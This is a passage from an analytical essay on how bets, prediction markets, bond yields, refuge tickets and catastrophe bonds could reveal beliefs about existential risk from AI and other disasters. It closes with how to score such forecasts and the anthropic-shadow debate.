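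The optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay the money years later. The pessimist has good reason to spend it, since saving it would leave her no better off if she is right. Jones thought the hard part of his "uninsurance" was convincing the other party that the seller would pay.

Let *d* be the probability that she fails to repay even though the world survives. The optimist now expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*B*, so his break-even probability becomes

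*p* = 1 − (*A*/*B*)(1 + *r*)^*T*/(1 − *d*).

In the five-year bet at 5% interest, the optimist should accept only if he thinks the probability of catastrophe is below 36%. A 10% chance that the pessimist will default lowers that limit to 29%, and a 30% chance lowers it to 9%. If the chance of default is above about 36%, he should refuse even if he is certain the world will survive. He can ask for a larger repayment instead. With a 10% chance of default, a repayment of $222 is worth as much to him as a certain $200. But a pessimist who intends to pay would then need to believe that the catastrophe was at least 43% likely. Honest borrowers therefore pay for dishonest ones, and some bets that both sides would have accepted without the risk of default never happen.

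For a twelve-year contract, Jones roughly estimated that a repayment of $2 for each $1 paid at the start should be enough with collateral, and maybe $4 without. If $2 is fair when repayment is certain, $4 is fair when half of borrowers default.

Grilo made a similar calculation before he bet. His money was in a fund that tracks global stocks, and he assumed a real return of 5% a year. At that rate, €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 over the life of the bet, so he needed to receive 60% of the €20,000 on average to break even, and he expected to receive 90%. He would break even if the risk of extinction were 40%, or 34% with a 10% allowance for default.

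The risk of default also probably grows with the pessimist's confidence, because someone who is nearly certain of disaster has little reason to keep money for the deadline or to worry about her reputation after it. One reader of Grilo's announcement argued that for this reason nobody could rationally accept such a bet in good faith. Colbourn replied that people who grab what they can in the short term had created the danger, and he said elsewhere that he valued his public reputation more than the sums involved. Grilo expected the world of 2027 to look much as it did when they bet, so he doubted that Colbourn would become desperate enough to withhold the money. This seems a fair judgement about a man who owns property and bet under his own name, but it wouldn't apply to an anonymous stranger.

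### Collateral that defeats the purpose

A third party could hold the pessimist's repayment until the deadline to protect the optimist against default, but then the pessimist should refuse the bet even if she is certain of disaster. If the deposit earns 5% a year, she must hand over about $157 to be sure of $200 in five years, and she has received only $100. This leaves her $57 short until the deadline, and if she is right about the catastrophe, she never gets the deposit back.

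Holding the stakes can be costly even for an ordinary bet. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* looks at a wager by the investor Warren Buffett on Long Bets, a site that holds stakes until a bet is decided. In an index fund, $1 million at the start of the bet would have grown to $1.85 million by February 2017, so Buffett's charity stood to receive little more from his victory than if he had held on to the money.

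The pessimist can avoid the problem by pledging something she uses in the meantime. One reader of Jones's post objected that if a person could raise only as much as her possessions were worth, she might as well sell them and spend the proceeds. Another answered that she needs somewhere to live before the apocalypse, and that a mortgage gives her both the house and the money. For a pessimist with land, iter.ca suggests a mortgage that postpones as much of the repayment as possible. Fewer banks have offered these since the 2008 financial crisis, but some smaller lenders still do.

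Securing a private bet in this way is harder. Colbourn considered pledging a house, but he had been told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He also considered programs that hold cryptocurrency and release it automatically. These require far more collateral than the debt because the cryptocurrency's price can collapse, so he would have had to lock up more money than with an ordinary deposit. A charge on property, drawn up by a lawyer in the country where the property is, seems the best option for a large bet, but for a bet of $100 it would cost more than the stake.

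### Can the pessimist gain at all?

The size of Grilo's bet led to a long public argument about whether Colbourn had made a mistake. One critic called the bet a sure loss for Colbourn, since he would have to pay if he was wrong and would be dead if he was right. Another wrote that no beliefs could make the bet rational for him.

Colbourn first answered that he wanted the money for prevention. He thought $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. Another reader added that preventing the catastrophe, if the money happened to do so, would be worth far more to Colbourn than the cost of paying back double. Colbourn also put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%. The charge that he faces a sure loss is therefore wrong, because at that probability he breaks even on average if interest is ignored, and at a 5% return he comes out about €1,600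 ahead in today's money.

A better objection was that he could have borrowed the money elsewhere. One critic estimated that a loan would have cost about €15,000 to repay, even at high interest, instead of €20,000 plus inflation. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could get loans secured on cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose his collateral if prices fell sharply. Over the same period, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%. By his own figures, the bet was a more expensive way to borrow, but it didn't put his collateral at risk.

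Yudkowsky argued that Colbourn had no obvious financial gain if he locked away the money he would owe, and at least one reader agreed. Colbourn didn't plan to lock it all away, and he expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double by the deadline if the world survived. Returns that high would make the bet profitable for him even if he thought there was no risk, so his acceptance is evidence of confidence in his investments as much as of fear of AI.

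He said openly that his main motive was publicity. He wanted to show that he was serious and to challenge people who were sure that AI posed no near-term danger. A bank loan wouldn't have done that, and he thought a smaller bet would have attracted less attention. He offered to bet up to $250,000, preferably against someone who dismissed the danger altogether, because betting against someone who half agreed with him would make a weaker point.

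Publicity is a good reason to accept a bet, but it makes the bet less useful as evidence of what the bettor believes. One reader complained that people present such bets as statements of belief when they expect to lose money and gain attention for their cause in return. The criticism also applies to sceptics, since a small bet against the end of the world is cheap advertising for someone known for winning bets. If Colbourn valued the publicity at €3,000, he would have expected to gain from the bet at any probability of catastrophe above about 22%, instead of 40%.

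### Money before or after the Rapture

Researchers can avoid the risk of default by offering participants a choice of gifts, so that participants never owe them money. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) did this with followers of Harold Camping, an American Christian broadcaster who had predicted that the Rapture, when God would take the faithful up to heaven, would come on 21 May 2011. It offered them a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later. The later payment would arrive after the predicted date, when a true believer would expect to have no use for it.

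People might also take the $5 because they are impatient or don't trust researchers to pay later. The researchers therefore offered the same choices to a control group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but had not accepted Camping's date. Almost all of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to $500 later, while most of the Adventists were willing to wait for much smaller sums.

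Interest hardly matters over four weeks, so the break-even probability for that choice is 1 − 5/500, or 99%. Augenblick and colleagues start from the idea that people may hold religious beliefs partly because they value the belief itself. If so, some believers should give up a testable claim once holding it would lose them enough money. The researchers tested this by varying the prizes and found that Camping's followers hardly responded to the amount at stake. The followers seem to have been sincere, but their prediction was wrong. Willingness to lose money on a prediction is good evidence that someone believes it, but is not by itself a reason for others to believe it.

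An organiser could use the same method for a five-year forecast by offering each forecaster $100 now or a larger sum in five years. It should work well for people who are almost certain of catastrophe. Someone who needs a 5% annual return and takes the $100 over $1,000 in five years must give the catastrophe a probability above 87%. For moderate forecasts, the sums people ask for differ too little to separate risk from impatience. At the same 5% return, a person who sees no risk should wait for anything above $128, and a person who sees a 10% risk should wait for anything above $142. But someone who sees no risk and is slightly more impatient, needing 7.2% a year, would also ask for $142. A control group can't correct for this unless its members are just as impatient as the forecasters. Forecasters would also have to trust the organiser for five years instead of four weeks.

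### Terms for a sound contract

Two people who still want a prepaid bet should agree on the following in writing.

1. The date by which the optimist must pay, and that there is no bet until the money arrives. If the money goes to a charity, they should name the legal body that will receive it and check the tax first. Grilo could have saved tax by routing his payment to PauseAI through a Dutch donor, but he asked several organisations and couldn't find one.
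2. The repayment, the price index that adjusts it, and the two months whose index values they will compare. The 2017 bet also covers an index that is abolished or becomes unreliable. The bettors would agree on another or ask a third party, and the general aim is that Caplan gets back twice what he paid.
3. The exact event, the deadline and the judge. Repayment should depend on what happens to humanity, not on whether the pessimist's own family is alive.
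4. When the repayment is due. A pessimist who has spent everything in expectation of the end could be given a year after the deadline to earn the money.
5. What happens if either bettor dies. Under the 2017 terms, Caplan's heirs can collect, and Yudkowsky's main heir has to pay only if he or she inherited more than $200 from him. For a larger bet, it is safer to make the debt a claim on the pessimist's estate.
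6. The security, if any, and which country's law applies. Some courts won't enforce a wager, so a lawyer may advise writing the bet as a loan that the optimist cancels if the catastrophe happens.
7. What the pessimist owes after a disaster that leaves survivors but destroys the currency or the banks. The parties could name goods she may deliver instead, or agree to cancel the debt.
8. A price for ending the bet early. In the five-year bet, for example, the pessimist could buy her way out after two years for about $132, which is $100 with interest at the rate the bet implies.

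On the day they sign, each bettor should also publish the probability they assign to the catastrophe, the return they could get elsewhere, the chance of default they assumed, and any other reason for betting.

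## Reading market prices as forecasts of catastrophe

A private prepaid bet shows, at best, something about what two people believe. A prediction market combines many people's bets on the same question into a single price. That price is often a good forecast for an election, but it is of very little use for human extinction, because people who bet on extinction can never collect.

### What a yes share is worth

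On a typical market, a yes share pays $1 if the event happens by the deadline and a no share pays $1 if it doesn't, so the two together cost about $1. Suppose yes shares on a candidate winning an election sell for 60 cents. Someone who thinks she has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents on each yes share. Someone who thinks she has a 50% chance expects to gain 10 cents on each no share, which costs 40 cents. Trading moves the price until the two sides balance, and people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

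A "yes" share in a market on human extinction pays only if nobody is left to collect, so it is worth nothing to a trader who holds it until the deadline, whether she puts the risk at 1% or 99%. A "no" share pays $1 in every future in which she could spend the money. Ignoring interest, anyone who would otherwise have saved the money should buy "no" shares at any price below $1, which pushes the "yes" price down to almost zero. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong, also concludes that traders have a reason to bet on "no" whatever they believe.

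Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* resolves to no if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. Only biological humans count, so if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by then, the market would resolve to yes and the holders of yes shares could still collect. That is about the only way to gain by holding yes shares until the market resolves. Yet about seven years before the deadline, traders there argued over whether 14% was absurd.

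One trader defended it with forecasts from Metaculus. He multiplied a 50% chance of weak AGI by the start of 2027, 48% for superintelligence within three years of that, 50% for a bad outcome, 75% for that outcome killing at least 95% of people, and 40% for the survivors dying out too. The product is 3.6%. He thought the true figure was much higher because the steps are correlated, but noted that Metaculus's direct forecast of extinction by 2100 was only 1.4%. He was arguing about the probability itself, as one would about an election, although the answer would not have helped a trader who cared only about winning.

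### Why the price stays above zero

Money staked on a no share is tied up until the deadline. October 2026 to January 2030 is about three and a quarter years, and at a return of 5% a year, $1 paid at the end of that period is worth 85 cents now. Someone who can earn 5% elsewhere has no reason to pay more than 85 cents for a no share, even if she is certain that humanity will survive. The yes price could therefore stay at 15%, because sceptics would earn no more by betting against it than by investing elsewhere. The table gives this ceiling for other periods and returns.

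| Time to deadline | 2% return elsewhere | 5% return | 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 3 years | 6% | 14% | 25% |
| 5 years | 9% | 22% | 38% |

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that bettors should stake only enough to grow into the promised sum, so a $100 bet on 2050 might tie up $10 today. This would work well for most long-range questions. On an extinction contract, it would remove the sceptics' reason to stay away, and they would push the price closer to zero without making it more informative.

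Sceptics leave the price alone because betting against it would lock up their money, but that doesn't explain why anyone buys yes shares. A speculator may buy at 5 cents because she expects frightening news to let her sell at 8 cents next month. She can profit even if the event never happens, as long as she finds a buyer who is more worried than she is or who expects to resell to someone who is. Other people buy to make a statement, which costs little on Manifold because most trading there uses a play currency called mana.

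Manifold has also offered interest-free loans on bets. A pessimist can use one to buy "yes" shares, and she will never repay it if the catastrophe happens. But the loans also free sceptics' stakes for other bets, which makes "no" shares more attractive, so overall they could raise or lower the price.

*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says such prices "trade more like opinion polls" and adds that traders holding NO shares can earn more elsewhere. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls the results mana-weighted polls. That seems right, and the people with the most mana and the strongest wish to be heard have the most influence on the price. In June 2026, a Manifold market created by Dillard on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% with 814 traders. We can reasonably infer that some of them are worried, but not that the risk is 14%.

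Manifold's good general record doesn't make these numbers reliable. In the notes to *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI*, Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. An error of that size hardly matters for an election, but it is larger than the gap between the XPT superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction by 2030 and a forecast of 4%. Self-resolving markets, which pay traders according to the last forecast, avoid the problem of the missing payout but not the other difficulties.

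### Real money on disasters that leave survivors

Market prices are more informative when traders expect to survive to collect their winnings. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which requires the deaths to occur in less than three months, Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. Traders can really bet only on the narrower case in which AI kills some 400 million people and Manifold still settles its bets. In March 2025 the market stood at 5%, with seven traders.

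The price a trader will pay, like a forecaster's report, also depends on how much she expects to value money after such a disaster, which an observer can't see.

AI systems that forecast without betting give a lower figure. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock. Its AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. By 2050, they put the chance at less than 5% for AI and 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause. The project also covers much smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, so people will be able to check some of its forecasts.

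Almost everyone would survive a single nuclear explosion and could collect on a bet, and traders have bet real money on one. According to AlienWP's *Polymarket pulls nuclear war betting markets after backlash*, a contract on Polymarket, a large prediction market, implied a chance of up to 19% in 2023, and another traded near 12% in 2025 on more than $1.7 million of bets. Both resolved no. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a wartime nuclear attack at about 1.2% a year, a tenth of the 2025 price. A year's lost interest at 5% explains less than half of that price. Traders may have had good reasons to think the year was unusually dangerous, or some may have paid for the excitement of a long shot. The wording also matters, because a contract on a "detonation" covers a test explosion unless its rules exclude one.

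Polymarket withdrew its latest contract on a nuclear detonation in March 2026, during the conflict with Iran. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that the contract had been up for a few hours and drawn close to $1 million in trades. Polymarket archived it instead of just closing it, though many older bets remain on the site. In April, the company also removed a market on downed U.S. pilots, according to Rogelberg's (2026) *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*.

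Critics quoted in The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) also warned that people with secret knowledge of military plans could profit from the market. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* defends insider trading in general, on the grounds that it makes the price more accurate even though it hurts other traders. This is correct for a reader who only wants a forecast. A government whose plans leak through the price has a stronger complaint, and so does anyone who fears that an official with a large bet might want the war to start. The danger of an official wanting the event to happen seems remote for a nuclear explosion but much less remote for an assassination.

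Under the American statute quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or an unlawful act. The agency's 2011 rule was stricter. According to Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026), it stated that exchanges "shall not list" such contracts. Polymarket long operated offshore and could offer bets on wars, while its American rival Kalshi mostly offered bets on sport.

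The CFTC published a replacement in June 2026, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). It approved the final rule on 4 December, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule lets the agency put a contract on one of the listed subjects through a 90-day review and block it, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). It takes effect 60 days after official publication. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting on sports* reports that Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, wants Congress to strike it down, though the president could veto that.

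Most of the legal fight is about sport, but the list of subjects also determines which catastrophes Americans can easily bet on. The list covers nuclear war and bioterrorism but doesn't mention natural pandemics, asteroids or AI accidents, although the agency can add activities it considers similar.

### The interest-rate argument

Interest rates avoid the problem of the worthless yes share, because people who expect to die soon can act on that belief by spending now. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish set out this argument in 2023 in *AGI and the EMH*. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what people know.)

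Consider someone deciding whether to save a little more for next year. Let *r* be the interest rate after inflation, *h* the yearly hazard of extinction, *ρ* her impatience, and *g* the rate at which she expects her spending to grow. Another number, *γ*, measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to her as she gets richer. She is content with her present savings when

(1 − *h*)(1 + *r*) = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*)^*γ*,

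and for small numbers this is close to

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *h*.

If the hazard rises while everything else stays the same, people save less and try to borrow more until the real interest rate has risen by about the same amount. Suppose *ρ* and *g* are both 1% and *γ* is 1. With no hazard, the real rate is about 2%. A 10% risk over five years means a hazard of 2.1% a year, which raises the rate to about 4.1%.

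The effect depends on how long the danger lasts. If the 10% risk is confined to the next five years, the yield on a five-year bond rises by about 2.1 percentage points, on a ten-year bond by 1.1, and on a thirty-year bond by 0.35. Five-year bonds are therefore the most useful for a five-year forecast.

The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether a person who accepts that figure should still pay into a pension. The risk would be a poor reason to cancel one. Assuming again that there is no such risk afterwards, a pension due in thirty years loses a tenth of its expected value, the same loss as if its yearly return fell by 0.35 percentage points.

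Some evidence suggests that fear of disaster reduces saving. The economist Joel Slemrod found in the 1980s that Americans saved less when the Doomsday Clock, a magazine's symbolic measure of the nuclear danger, stood closer to midnight. But other things also changed over those years, and the clock reflects the opinion of a few experts rather than of savers.

Chow and his co-authors concluded from the low long-term rates of the time that investors didn't expect powerful AI within about thirty years, whether it turned out well or badly. Their argument covers both outcomes because a safe AI that made everyone rich would raise *g*, and people who expect to be rich have less reason to save, which pushes rates up. Low rates are therefore evidence against both an early catastrophe and an early boom, but high rates can't show which of the two people expect.

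Real bond yields can hardly be used to detect a risk of catastrophe below a few per cent, because other things move them too much. Real yields on ten-year US government bonds rose by more than two points during 2022 because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. A 10% risk of catastrophe over five years would add about as much to five-year yields. A 0.1% risk should add only 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's movements.

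Low interest rates are ambiguous evidence about whether people fear extinction, because AI may also give them reasons to save. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to it may save more, and so may anyone who thinks wealth will buy safety or influence in a crisis. Uncertainty about future income also generally encourages saving. This extra saving lowers interest rates and could offset the rise that a fear of extinction would cause.

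Another objection is that very few investors have thought seriously about the question, and a few worried people cannot move the market for government debt. Chow and his co-authors treat this as an opportunity for anyone who thinks rates are too low. Such an investor can borrow cheaply and spend, or bet that long-term bonds will fall in price. Unlike a yes share, the bet against bonds can pay before a catastrophe, as soon as enough other people become worried. If the real yield on a thirty-year bond that pays everything at maturity rises from 2% to 3%, its price falls by about 25%.

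Waiting for the others can be ruinous, however. If yields fall to 1% first, the same bond gains 34%, and a trader who has bet against it with borrowed money may have to close her position at a loss before anyone agrees with her. The blog Strange Loop Canon makes this point about betting on doom through financial markets generally. Its writer first suspected that pessimists were making excuses for not betting, since a person who expects visible warnings could keep buying options that pay if share prices crash. He changed his mind about those who expect no warnings, because if the day before the catastrophe looks like any other day, opinion will never move in time to pay them.

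This weakens the inference from interest rates but doesn't invalidate it. A person who fears catastrophe can save less without predicting what other investors will do, and if most people with money thought they had a 10% chance of dying by 2031, rates would very probably be higher. But low rates can't show that these people have looked into the matter, or that the minority who have are wrong.

### Bond yields when new AI models appear

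The level of interest rates depends on too many things to reveal much about AI, so some economists look at how rates change around news. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors more afraid of extinction, or more hopeful of a boom, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks.

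Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall with a model much like the equation above. In that model, investors either came to expect slower growth or gave a lower probability to extreme outcomes, meaning extinction or an economy so rich that scarcity ends. Changes in how uncertain people were about growth didn't seem to explain the results. The method can thus separate some explanations, but it can't distinguish changed expectations of extinction from changed expectations of unlimited wealth, which matters most here, because yields respond to both in the same direction.

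A price also responds only to the part of the news that investors hadn't expected. If they had feared that a new model would be more powerful than it was, yields could fall on its release even though AI had advanced. There were few major releases in those two years, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. The result is decent evidence that these releases didn't cause widespread fear among bondholders, but it is poor evidence about the size of the risk and doesn't cover the far more capable systems released since.

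Share prices could help to show whether investors expect extinction or an AI boom. Expecting extinction should lower the prices of both shares and long-term bonds, while expecting a boom should lower bond prices but raise the expected profits of at least some companies. But shares and bonds can also both fall when interest rates rise for ordinary reasons, so the comparison has to account for what else happened at the time.

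### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed trading refuge tickets, which would be valuable in a catastrophe. Each ticket would let its holder enter a well-stocked shelter during a stated period. The ticket might save her life if disaster struck, so she would have a reason to buy it even though money would then be useless.

Let *p* be the probability of such a disaster in the period, *s* the chance that the ticket saves a holder who would otherwise have died, and *V* what that holder would pay for certain survival in the world that followed. To a buyer who can easily afford it, the ticket is worth *p* × *s* × *V*. With a 1% risk, a 50% chance of being saved and a *V* of $1 million, that is $5,000. An observer who sees only the price can't infer the 1% risk, because she doesn't know *s* or *V*, and life after a catastrophe might be worth much less to the buyer than life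 now.

Comparing tickets for different years avoids part of this problem. If a ticket for 2030 costs twice as much as one for 2028, after allowing for interest, and the shelter would be equally good in both years, traders must think the risk is twice as high in 2030. Prices would then be a better guide to how the risk changes over time than to how high it is.

A ticket is also worthless in a disaster that kills the people inside the shelter. Its price could reflect the risk of a pandemic or a nuclear winter that occupants might survive, but not the risk of an AI that hunted down the last survivors. Traders would have to believe they could reach the shelter in time and that the guards would honour tickets once money had lost its value. If only the very rich bought tickets, the price might mostly reflect how little $5,000 matters to them.

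### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Insurers already sell some natural disaster risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. The investor puts up money, which a separate legal entity holds as collateral, and receives high interest. If a specified hurricane or earthquake happens, the investor loses some or all of the collateral, which pays for the damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI, with the developers paying the interest.

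The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average. They would demand a return of 10% to 14% a year, which is the 2% plus four to six times that amount for taking on a new and poorly understood risk. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. Developers with better safety practices, as measured by an independent index that does not exist yet, would pay less.

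Inferring a probability from a bond's interest rate is harder than setting the rate, because the answer depends on how much investors want beyond their expected loss. If a bond pays 12% and investors want six times the expected loss on top of the loss itself, they expect to lose about 1.7% a year. If they want only twice the expected loss on top, they expect to lose 4%. According to the proposal, a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would signal a higher risk than developers had assumed. But it could equally mean that investors dislike unfamiliar contracts, or that they already own too many AI shares, which would probably fall on the day the bond failed.

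The trigger also determines which event the price reflects. A bond that pays after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. One that pays when an AI gains unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources would be fast, but could pay out for a harmless event. A bond could also pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a threshold, but a careful developer would then share the cost of a careless one's mistakes.

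An expected loss of 2% a year is close to the annual risk implied by a 10% chance of extinction within five years, but the bonds cover very different events, such as a cyberattack that badly damages a power grid. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, half a billion dollars of collateral would come to about 60 cents for each person killed. The bonds' prices could reflect the risk of AI accidents that leave courts, banks and investors working, and such accidents might be useful early signs of something worse. The risk of extinction would not lead investors to demand more interest on these bonds than on others, because extinction would make all bonds worthless.

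## Scoring the forecast or bet when the window closes

The table scores four forecasts for the case where the window closes without a catastrophe. It also compares each with the 0.1% forecast using a likelihood ratio, which is one forecast's probability of survival divided by the other's. The ratio measures how much more probable survival was under one forecast than under the other.

| Forecast of catastrophe | Brier score | Log score | Evidence in favour of the 0.1% forecast |
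|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | None |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 1.01 to one |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.223 | 1.25 to one |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.303 | 10 to one |

If no catastrophe occurs before the window closes, the lower forecast always scores better, and a forecast of zero scores perfectly. The 20% forecaster's Brier score is then 40,000 times the 0.1% forecaster's (lower is better). But she gave survival an 80% chance and he gave it 99.9%, so the evidence favours him by only 1.25 to one. Log scores are easier to interpret here, because the difference between the two forecasters' scores is the natural logarithm of this likelihood ratio.

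To update, a reader multiplies her earlier odds on the two forecasters by this ratio. If she began evenly divided between 20% and 0.1%, her probability for the higher forecast is now 0.8/(0.8 + 0.999), or 44.5%. Her own forecast for another window like this one falls from about 10% to 9%. If she began evenly divided between 90% and 0.1%, a single window without a catastrophe lowers her probability for the higher forecast much further, from 50% to 9%.

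If the catastrophe had happened, her trust in the 20% forecaster would have risen from 50% to 99.5%. After an extinction, nobody would be left to make that update, so survivors see only the small decreases in trust and never the large increase that would balance them.

### How many quiet windows it takes

A ratio of 20 to 1 is a common standard for strong evidence. Reaching it takes a number of windows without a catastrophe equal to the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, divided by the difference between the two log scores.

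| Forecasts compared | Quiet windows needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | About 331 | 1,655 |
| 20% and 1% | 15 | 75 |
| 20% and 0.1% | 14 | 70 |
| 90% and 0.1% | 2 | 10 |

These numbers assume that each forecaster gives the same probability for every window and that the windows are independent. Few people would keep the same probability for AI, since most expect the danger to change as the technology does.

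If the risk were 20% per five-year window, humanity would have only a 4% chance of surviving all 14 windows of the 70-year test. The test can therefore show that the pessimist was wrong, but it will probably never finish if she is right.

### Why the world survived

A likelihood ratio based on survival alone does not account for why people survived. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both see a 50% chance that much more capable AI arrives within the window. If it does, the pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and the optimist puts it at 1%. Both put it at zero if it doesn't, so their overall forecasts are 45% and 0.5%.

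| What happens | Pessimist's probability | Optimist's probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI doesn't arrive | 50% | 50% | None |
| The AI arrives and humanity survives | 5% | 49.5% | 9.9 to one for the optimist |
| The AI arrives and causes a catastrophe | 45% | 0.5% | 90 to one for the pessimist |

Someone who knew only that humanity had survived would favour the optimist by 1.8 to one, the ratio of the two forecasters' probabilities of survival (99.5% and 55%). That ratio is too high if the AI never arrived and far too low if it did. This will matter when the first bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky falls due in 2030. If nobody has built an AI of the kind Yudkowsky fears, Caplan will deserve his money, but the result won't be evidence of what such an AI would do.

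The parties may also disagree about the precondition. Suppose the pessimist had given the AI a 90% chance of arriving and the optimist had given it 10%. If it didn't arrive, the evidence would favour the optimist by nine to one, but only on timing. If it arrived and did no harm, the pessimist would have been right about timing and the optimist about danger. A single score would make them look almost equal, because their probabilities for that combined outcome would be 9% and 9.9%. Scoring the two questions separately would favour the pessimist by nine to one on timing and the optimist by 9.9 to one on danger.

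People may also have prevented the disaster, perhaps because of the warning. Suppose the pessimist had said that good safeguards would cut the risk after the AI's arrival from 90% to 20%, while the optimist had said 1% either way. If the AI arrives with those safeguards and nothing happens, the result favours the optimist only slightly, because he gave it a 99% chance and the pessimist gave it 80%. The pessimist can use this defence only if she named the safeguards and gave both numbers beforehand. Otherwise she could credit almost any new law or company policy with preventing the disaster.

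### The anthropic shadow

A pessimist can object to all these calculations. Nobody could reach the deadline and find humanity extinct, whatever the risk was, so she can argue that observing survival shouldn't count against her forecast.

The objection comes from research on natural disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (*Anthropic Shadow*, 2010) point out that some events can't appear in our past because they would have prevented us from existing. No geologist will ever find that an asteroid 100 km across hit the Earth in the last million years, even if such asteroids are a real threat. They call this gap in the record the anthropic shadow, and argue that it makes such disasters look less likely than they are.

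Their simplest model has a catastrophe that happens in a given period with probability *P*, and that humanity survives with probability *Q*. For people alive afterwards, the probability that it happened is

*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, the result is 1/11, or 9.1%. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as *Q* falls towards zero, so Ćirković et al. conclude that history gives no reliable estimate of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

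Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it leaves out the evidence from survival. For example, suppose humanity has lived through 11 periods and one huge volcanic eruption, each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and the eruption rate is either 1/2 or 1/11 per period.

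- Surviving all 11 periods is much more probable at the lower rate. This favours 1/11 by about 281 to one.
- Among worlds that survive, a single eruption is more typical of the higher rate. This favours 1/2 by about 3.9 to one.
- Together, the evidence favours 1/11, the rate in the record, by about 72 to one.

Thomas thinks the shadow's defenders focus on the second effect and neglect the first. He compares the situation to flipping a coin beside a dog that sometimes barks at heads. Once the owner has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about whether the coin is fair.

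Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She could have found Earth dead, so when she finds it alive, she can surely infer that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history and geology. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect what they infer about volcanoes.

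The opposite intuition often comes from examples of biased samples. If a researcher seeks out centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their lack of fatal heart attacks is no evidence about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians anyway. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for it. Thomas argues that neither case exactly matches humanity's, so the analogy can't answer the question without a calculation.

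The calculation could still depend on how people should reason about their own place among all observers. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies two well-known rules to the Cold War. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person reasons as if she were picked at random from everyone who ever lives in her world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she also starts by giving more probability to worlds with more people. In the example, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and half the possible worlds never have one. For someone living after a cold war, both rules favour the lower risk by 90 to one, the ratio of the chances of survival (90% to 1%).

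Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which shares its title with Thomas's paper, led to a longer debate. One commenter, Trammell, considered a yearly extinction risk that was equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After one safe year in a world that could last two, both rules lower the probability of the higher risk to 36%. Another, Lukas Finnveden, found that SSA gives 38.5% if there are two planets instead of one. Trammell replied that the difference comes from the doomsday argument, a separate puzzle about observers, and would have existed before the safe year. Keeping the probability at 50% would require a rule that first picks a time and then picks among the worlds with people alive at that time, and he doubted that anyone defends such a rule.

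Thomas's argument seems right, though not everyone is equally sure. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier critique, warns that its writer is extremely uncertain, and Rose put the chance of eventually agreeing completely with Thomas above 80%.

The shadow would mainly help the people with the most extreme forecasts. If survival were no evidence at all, a reader evenly divided between forecasts of 20% and 0.1% would keep 50% confidence in the higher one instead of dropping slightly to 44.5%. A reader evenly divided between 90% and 1% would also stay at 50%, instead of dropping to 9%.

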